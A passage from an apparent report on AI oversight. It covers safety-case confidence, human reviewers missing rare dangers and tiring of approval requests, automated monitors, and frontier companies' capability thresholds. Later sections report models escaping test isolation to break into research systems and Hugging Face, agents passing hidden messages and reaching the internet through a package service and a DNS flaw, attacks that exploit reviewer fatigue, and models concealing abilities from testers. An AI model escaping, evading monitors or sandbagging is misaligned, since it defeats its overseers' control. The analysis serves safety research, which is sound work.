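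*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0, which checks the logic of the argument, rates the evidence for each claim and combines the ratings, though combining them is difficult. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true and each is 95% certain, confidence in the conclusion is 60% when the doubts are independent, but it could be anywhere from 50% to 95% depending on how the doubts overlap.

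The chance that a safety argument is wrong can also add far more risk than the argument estimates. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion because the agent can't reach the payment system. If there is a 1% chance that the agent can reach it, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it can, the overall risk is at least 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the probability of such assumptions separately and, to be cautious, treating a false assumption as a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly warns that statistical certificates for agents on multi-step tasks depend on assumptions that audits don't test, and that changing those assumptions can change the result substantially.

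One common kind of safety case argues that a model lacks the ability to cause the harm, which can be easier to support than a claim about a very low failure rate. Suppose expert testers would find a dangerous ability 90% of the time if a model had it, and would wrongly report it 10% of the time if it didn't. By Kaur's formula, one failed attempt to find the ability cuts the odds that the model has it by a factor of nine, and a second, independent failure cuts them by another factor of nine. If the testers would wrongly report the ability 85% of the time, one failed attempt cuts the odds by only a third. Measuring the 90% rate requires a model known to have the ability, and Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result. The calculation overstates the evidence if the model hides its ability from the testers.

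### What an overseer may claim

| Claimed failure rate, at most | Clean trials needed | What an overseer may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | A measured limit, for inputs like those in the test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | The same, with a larger test than any of the eight Kaur examined |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | A measured limit from large automated tests, or an estimate by altering the model |
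| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | A limit for ordinary use, from replayed or real conversations, but not for attackers |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | Usually a forecast, which may be wrong by a factor of ten or more |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | No measured rate, only an argument that specific safeguards block specific causes |

The boundaries between the rows depend on how hard each trial is to run. A company can generate 300,000 short replies much more easily than 300,000 week-long projects, so for long tasks even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too low to test for. Any significant change to the model or its tools also weakens the old evidence, because the trials were run on a different system.

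The company could not show by testing that its laboratory ordering agent buys a dangerous chemical less than once in a billion orders. But it could restrict purchases to an approved list and test the short program that enforces the list. It would still be uncertain whether a chemist had left something dangerous on the list and whether the agent had another way to place an order, but people can investigate both questions directly.

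## How much checking people can do well

People can check a list of approved chemicals because it is short and changes slowly. An agent's daily output is long and changes quickly, but smooth, stepwise and tail-weighted schedules are all based on the assumption that more human oversight increases safety. In the review model, each hour of review removed the same fraction of the remaining loss, no matter how tired the reviewer was or how rarely anything was wrong.

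### A reviewer's day

Suppose the company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 3,333 hours a day, or 417 people working eight-hour days. If people checked only the most suspicious 1%, as flagged by an automated screen, they would have 1,000 actions to check. That would take about 33 hours, or about four people working eight-hour days.

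Suppose also that one action in 100,000 is dangerous and that the screen flags 90% of dangerous actions. The reviewers see about one dangerous action in every 1,100 flags. Each reviewer checks about 240 flags a day, and so sees a dangerous action about once a week. If the reviewers recognise every one they see, the company stops 90% of its dangerous actions.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

People are bad at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published the founding experiment in 2005. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

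Trained professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory. Rarity was not the only difference, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, but one would expect people to try harder with what they took to be real patients.

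The company's dangerous actions are rarer still, at 0.09% of flags. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied a phone game in which players search X-rays of luggage for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the company's reviewers did as badly, it would stop 24% of its dangerous actions instead of 90%. This is only a rough guide, because players of a game have nothing at stake and spotting a knife in a suitcase is different from judging a command.

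*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could distinguish targets from everything else about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they became much more inclined to answer "absent". Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. The shift toward "absent" was larger when people were told after every answer whether they were right, probably because nearly all of this feedback confirmed that nothing was there. A reviewer whose approvals almost never lead to trouble gets similar feedback. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

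Because the problem is mostly reluctance to say "present", some remedies reduce misses but increase false alarms. Kunar and colleagues found this when they falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that failed altogether, including a forced delay before answering, so a countdown on the "approve" button may achieve little.

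Planting known targets works better. Airport scanners already do this by inserting fictitious weapons into images of luggage. When Becker and colleagues mixed 50 planted targets into 250 real searches and gave feedback on each planted one, people found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so planting would do little to help reviewers catch a danger that nobody had thought of. At the study's ratio, the company would add 200 planted flags a day, which would take up most of another reviewer's time.

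Long hours may affect how well people check less than the rarity of what they are looking for. Wartime studies found that radar operators began missing submarines after about 30 minutes, and some employers still limit continuous screening work for this reason. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found no such decline among 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women. Across 200 consecutive cases, the experts' cancer detection rate held steady, while the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. They chose their own pace and breaks, and typically spent 36 seconds on a case.

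### Alarms that are usually false

Hospital staff face a related problem, because their monitors raise far more alarms than there are emergencies. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a 12-day count at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore that averaged 350 alerts per bed per day. It also describes a week in a children's intensive care unit, where staff recorded 2,176 alarms. Of these, 68% were false, staff had set off 26%, and only 5.5% led to a change in treatment. That is still about one alarm in 18, some 60 times the rate of real problems in the company's queue.

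Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Some nurses ignore alarms or switch them off, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*. The US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths. *Nurse Competence on Physiologic Monitors Use* notes that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, attributed most alarm-related deaths to alarm fatigue. Alarms can still help. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found positive effects in 14, mainly negative effects in 30 and mixed effects in four.

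Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of this fatigue. People may have too many alerts to sort through, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. An agent that asks forty times a day to run the same command could create both problems.

Automation complacency is the tendency to stop watching a system because it usually works. People supervising an agent are especially prone to it because they are also trying to get their own work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the same person has to pursue a goal, judge the agent's choices and foresee their consequences, often at a pace no one can keep up with.

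### What people do with an agent's requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because someone who read every request closely would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless.

An experiment in the same article is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated alternative. Even so, a fall of more than two-thirds within a session is hard to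 attribute to low motivation alone.

People check better when they get fewer requests and when problems are more common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who decided on every action blocked these seven 60% of the time. Some of the actions they let through were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of these participants allowed.

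But cutting the number of requests did not by itself improve people's decisions. A second group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" 81% of the time and received about 11 requests instead of 18, yet blocked only 40% of the seven actions. People who have written rules may feel protected by them and possibly become complacent, but Yan's experiment can't confirm this because the designs differed in several ways.

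Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval about twice as often as new users. The rise is gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign of accumulating trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect habit or fatigue. Participants described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore misclassify tired users as permissive.

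Many users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code is in that file.

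### How extra requests can reduce safety

Suppose the company responds to a near miss by requiring approval for more actions. More of the dangerous actions now reach a reviewer, but the reviewer has more to read and may catch a smaller share of them. If q is the share of dangerous actions that reach the reviewer and r is the share of those that the reviewer catches, the overall share caught is q × r. The extra requests help only if q rises by a larger factor than r falls.

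Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of requests, C, and then tires. The chance of catching a dangerous action at request number n is

r(n) = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

for n above C, and it never falls below 20%. With C at 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests and one dangerous action in five from the 65th onwards. The table applies this to the company, with invented figures for q and with dangerous actions equally likely to appear anywhere in the queue.

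| Requests a day | Dangerous actions that reach the reviewer | Average share of those caught | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 50 | 90% | 87% | 78% |
| 100 | 95% | 56% | 53% |
| 200 | 100% | 38% | 38% |

Increasing the number of requests from 25 to 200 produces eight times as many recorded approvals, but the share of dangerous actions stopped falls by more than half. A company that measured its oversight by counting approvals would see a large improvement. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and the company can't tell from that count whether its reviewers still have it.

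Turan applied the model to 125 coding actions, many deliberately hard to judge. With C at 25, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when 64% of all actions were sent to the reviewer, and 57% got through when all were sent. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. The breast-screening experts did not tire this way, though Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests accumulated. The model is therefore more plausible for routine requests that interrupt other work than for experts who set their own pace.

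Attackers could also exploit a tired reviewer. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. If the system sent 88% of routine actions for approval, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. If it sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause approval fatigue deliberately.

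Fatigue also complicates the cost model, because the company can no longer set review hours for each task separately. If checking refunds makes a reviewer slightly worse at checking chemical orders, the company has to count the extra mistakes on chemical orders, as well as the reviewer's hourly fee, when it decides how many refunds to check.

### What software can scale

Automated monitoring doesn't get worse as the queue grows. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and that rate stayed level however long the session lasted. Human review would have added little, because testers had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed. If the testers and the check had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of them.

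The company can also adjust in small steps how much an automated monitor reads and how closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that skips file reads and edits within the user's own project. For most other actions, a fast filter gives a one-word verdict, and only flagged actions go to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. In a sample of Anthropic's own traffic, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%.

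On 100,000 actions a day, those rates would produce about 8,500 and 400 false flags. At two minutes per flag, checking them would take 35 reviewers in the first case and fewer than two in the second. But the share of unauthorised actions that got through rose from about 7% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

Human attention can't rise smoothly with the stakes, because the company can hire a fifth reviewer but can't ask the other four to be 3% more attentive. It can gradually increase the share of actions it samples at random, but reviewers will find even fewer real problems in that sample than among screened actions, since only one action in 100,000 is dangerous before screening. Software can skim every action and examine a gradually larger share more closely as the stakes rise. However, it can cost nearly as much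 as running the agent, and it tends to repeat the same mistakes.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code may not want it to overwrite the shared history. Users can say better than any monitor what they agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

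People also seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but users can't be approving plans by reflex. Manheim and Homewood warn that someone whose job is to approve a decision the system has already made provides only a "veneer" of oversight, and legally requiring human oversight, as the EU AI Act does, doesn't remove that danger.

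The company's four reviewers have about 33 hours a day between them. They could spend two minutes on each of 1,000 flags, or 20 minutes on each of 100 decisions, such as whether to approve a plan for changing production code, add a chemical to the approved list or give an agent access to a new system. The second option is a stepwise schedule for people, in which a few actions get their full attention and the rest get none. The automated monitor would check every action quickly and a share of them more deeply, with that share rising smoothly with the stakes.

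## Capability thresholds at frontier AI companies

Deciding whether to release a new frontier model is rare and important enough to deserve a reviewer's full attention. Since 2023, the companies that build these models have published rules for the decision, and the rules mostly tighten in steps. Once a model's abilities cross a threshold, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it or, at the highest level, before developing it further. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to apply their rules to models at or near a threshold, so there is now some evidence of how the rules work in practice.

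### If-then commitments

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, centred on if-then commitments. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to strengthen its protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

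OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar policies. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from 2024, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each one marks an ability that could lead to severe harm without precautions, and the company tests its models regularly so that it has some warning before they reach a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists two commitments that matter a good deal for what happened later: to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, and to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their abilities.

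OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a document from December 2023, sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it.

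| Rating | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | Security controls at the High standard; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use; work on better cyberdefence |
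| Critical | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and writes working attacks on them, with no human help; or plans and carries out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |

At the Critical threshold, development halts only until OpenAI has worked out which safeguards would be good enough, and OpenAI makes that decision itself.

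The framework is also limited to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI deals with lesser harms by other means.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

A capability threshold requires tests that can show whether a model has crossed it. Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were also supposed to give warning before a model reached a threshold, by a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. After a year, Anthropic (2026) conceded in its log of policy changes that its methods couldn't predict abilities that far ahead with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. The company had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six.

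In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers. At the time, Anthropic could no longer show that its models were below the threshold for these safeguards, though it was not sure that any had crossed it.

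The evidence has not become much clearer since. Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that are quick to run, so the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that a novice could use the model to make a weapon. Anthropic calls this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a large trial in a working laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

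Anthropic put safeguards in place as soon as it could not rule out the danger, and it found them manageable. Under the cost model, this is the right time to act when nobody knows exactly where a danger begins.

Acting early did little to persuade anyone else, though. Anthropic had hoped that rival companies and governments would also act once a model crossed a threshold. But a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to spend money on the problem.

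Anthropic had similar trouble with its AI R&D-4 threshold, which covers models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said the judgement was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In effect, Anthropic had stopped relying on a trigger it could barely measure and added one that was much easier to check.

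### From levels to arguments

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It still has capability thresholds. The four cover help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets, and the automation of research in fields such as AI. For each threshold, the policy gives Anthropic's own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do, but it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

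A model crosses the first threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them. These include:

- classifiers at least as robust as its original ones;
- exemptions from the classifiers only for trusted users;
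- continual attempts to break the safeguards, with payments to outsiders who succeed;
- a number of security controls against theft of the weights.

The industry recommendation mentions some likely measures, but it mainly calls for developers to have a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights.

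Anthropic switched from lists of controls to arguments because it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. It also concluded that thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels. A model may be dangerous in biology but bad at sabotage, and a single level for both would hide the difference. The new approach resembles a safety case. Its drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

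Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It covers the models' abilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards in place, and explains whether Anthropic believes the models' benefits justify the risks. Because these reviews are periodic, nobody has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold before examining it. Comparing risks with benefits is also closer to the cost model behind smooth schedules than to a fixed limit.

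One important jump remains, since outsiders must review the risk report for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). When the rewrite took effect, no Anthropic model required an outside review, but since April the trust that helps govern the company has been able to request one anyway.

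### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a rating of Critical, its highest threshold, for an unreleased model called Astra. It had rated no earlier model above High for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and introduced monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

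By 1 September OpenAI had decided to rate Astra Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws. Since some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, it produced a complete attack on a well-protected browser. Opening a single file in the browser let the attack run commands on the computer.

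In OpenAI's tests of the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, though a result of zero is weaker evidence if there were few tests. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and that it could release Astra, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

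The framework describes the Critical threshold in some detail but gives no comparable measure of sufficient safeguards. Astra still complied with 8.5% of the trick requests, leaving the classifiers and other layers to catch them. OpenAI had fixed the threshold in advance, which is supposed to relieve the pressure to release, but it still had to judge whether the safeguards were good enough while it had a product waiting.

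Read literally, the framework required OpenAI to halt Astra's development until it had specified a Critical standard. The actual slowdown was more gradual than the complete halt the table describes. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. One could still argue that this kept to the rule's purpose, since OpenAI wrote stricter requirements and kept work on hold until it met them.

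It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused, because the two-week pause came after an accident with a different model.

### An unmonitored model

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models inside its own systems, with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the barriers meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that agents that were supposed to be separate left each other messages as files in an internal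 service for software packages, and used the same service to reach the internet.

OpenAI had a monitoring system, but it was not running on the model that escaped. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as reported in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and staff use of frontier models. The company did not monitor all of the other runs in which models could use tools.

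The review model gives a rough idea of what such a mistake can cost. With a set-up cost of $1,000, review became worthwhile at an expected loss of about $1,618. Suppose the company estimates a task's expected loss at $1,000 when the true figure is $100,000, so it does no review and loses $100,000 on average. If it had paid the set-up cost anyway and bought the 3.2 hours of review that the smooth schedule sets for a $1,000 task, its total cost would have been about $21,000. With the right estimate, the total would have been about $2,400.

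OpenAI's problem was a bad estimate of the model, and moving the threshold slightly would not have fixed it. A smooth schedule would have relied on the same estimate but left some oversight in place.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. The research model, which no customers used, did not have those safeguards.

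The new monitoring system examines a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. It sends anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

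OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The figure varies a lot between kinds of work and is relative to the monitored models only, not to all of OpenAI's computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not revealed what share of its total computing it now monitors. The Partnership on AI has warned that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, which is far more than OpenAI's estimate.

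In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning and for tests with tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This new threshold roughly matched the capability of the model in the last accident, so it would not help if OpenAI underestimated a smaller model next time. By November, OpenAI had extended monitoring to everything its frontier models produced in research and to all staff use of models with tools.

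### Three stages instead of two ratings

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards that vary over a model's life cycle. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the cycle has three stages, and a model has to pass a safety review to move from one to the next.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. When staff start using the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI then depends more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. For public release, OpenAI adds outside testing of its most capable models beforehand and investigates suspicious accounts afterward.

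These boundaries are easier to defend than one based on a hacking test. Giving a model access to the company's source code makes it more dangerous regardless of anyone's estimate of its skill, and the staff who grant the access know exactly when it happens. OpenAI isolates models most strictly in research, even though they have no customers yet, partly because they haven't finished their safety training and partly because training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

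The research controls failed again in September. An agent working on a search task found a mistake in the settings of the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added two independent layers of blocking. A new central system, Control Room, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't include a way to stop it.

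The three stages have not formally replaced the High and Critical ratings. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify this. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a revised framework, so the thresholds of April 2025 apparently still applied.

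### The dispute over broken commitments

Critics argue that the companies weaken their commitments when keeping them would become burdensome. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accusing the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" when its 2025 framework stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models adapted with further training). He was still "overall happy" that OpenAI had updated the framework. Others objected that it no longer covered AI's ability to persuade people.

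One change in Anthropic's log fits the critics' account better. The ASL-3 security standard had always made an exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic describes this as a minor revision. The change may have been sensible, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to assume so when it narrowed the standard just before having to meet it.

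The biggest change came in the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, and Axios reported that the new policy rolled back that promise. A later revision makes clear that Anthropic is still free to pause, which is much weaker than a promise.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the group responsible for carrying out the company's policy. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists.

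Defenders reply that the thresholds did change what companies built. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers for dangerous biology and chemistry. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the classifiers exist, and the company needed them to comply with ASL-3. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

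A second defence is that no company can meet the highest standards alone. For its higher levels, Anthropic had envisaged protection against state-backed attackers. A report from the research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable of these attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

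Anthropic also argues that a careful company that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace, and would lose the chance to do safety research on the newest models. It has promised to follow its recommendations for the whole industry in some situations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. OpenAI also now wants companies and governments to control the pace of development together.

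The defence is strongest for security, because a company can't promise to build something that experts consider impossible, and admitting this is better than redefining the standard. It is weaker as a reason to drop the pause, because a company that can't build the required protection can still stop training. Anthropic concedes that it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses while reckless competitors carry on. OpenAI held back parts of its work for several weeks in 2026 and then released Astra, so a company can evidently survive a short pause. No frontier company has tried an open-ended pause, which would be much harder to survive.

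The critics are right that Anthropic no longer commits to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do.

### Which arguments for thresholds hold up

The evidence partly supports the argument from commitment. The thresholds held when the company could put the required safeguards in place, as with ASL-3. They were dropped or loosened when the safeguards were impossible or would have meant stopping. For a threshold to bind anyone, changes to it should be rare, large and visible. Anthropic's changes have been visible, since it publishes every version of its policy, but they have not been rare. The policy went through nine versions in under three years, five of them between late February and early July 2026, though several of the revisions were small.

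Shared thresholds were also supposed to help competitors coordinate, but the companies draw their lines in different places. Under Anthropic's policy, one sign of dangerously automated AI research is that progress has doubled in speed. One of OpenAI's signs for a Critical rating is that a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. The two companies measure from different baselines, so an outsider couldn't easily tell which was stricter. The general form of the policy and some of the safeguards did spread between companies.

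The case for indivisible safeguards is the strongest. In both July and September, models escaped through one gap in a set of barriers that otherwise seems to have worked. So above some level of hacking ability, a developer needs complete isolation with several independent barriers, while below that level a simpler arrangement is enough.

The work of setting up the same safeguard also matters. OpenAI had to rebuild its research environments, and a significant number of Astra's workloads had still not moved to the new ones in mid-August. By contrast, the 20% overhead of its monitoring grows with the amount of work monitored, so a company has little reason to start monitoring suddenly at some level of ability. The overhead also doesn't justify leaving a model unmonitored because it seems weak.

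The record offers less support for the idea that danger itself jumps. Anthropic's difficulty with biology is what one would expect if models improve by degrees and differ in which steps they can help with. Astra was a large advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found no single score at which a model became Critical and had to combine benchmarks with expert judgement. Both companies responded to the uncertainty by taking the more cautious option.

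OpenAI's safeguards have also risen more smoothly than its ratings. It first rated a model High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and did not confirm a Critical rating until September. The framework required no change in between, but OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch.

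## Tiers set in law, by use and by training compute

Anthropic and OpenAI can change their own thresholds whenever they choose. Thresholds in law are harder to change, and they also bind companies that would never have set any themselves. Lawmakers have so far relied mainly on two triggers, what people use a system for and how much computation went into training it. The European Union mostly sorts AI systems by use, but it also singles out models by training compute, as do California and New York.

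### Four tiers of use

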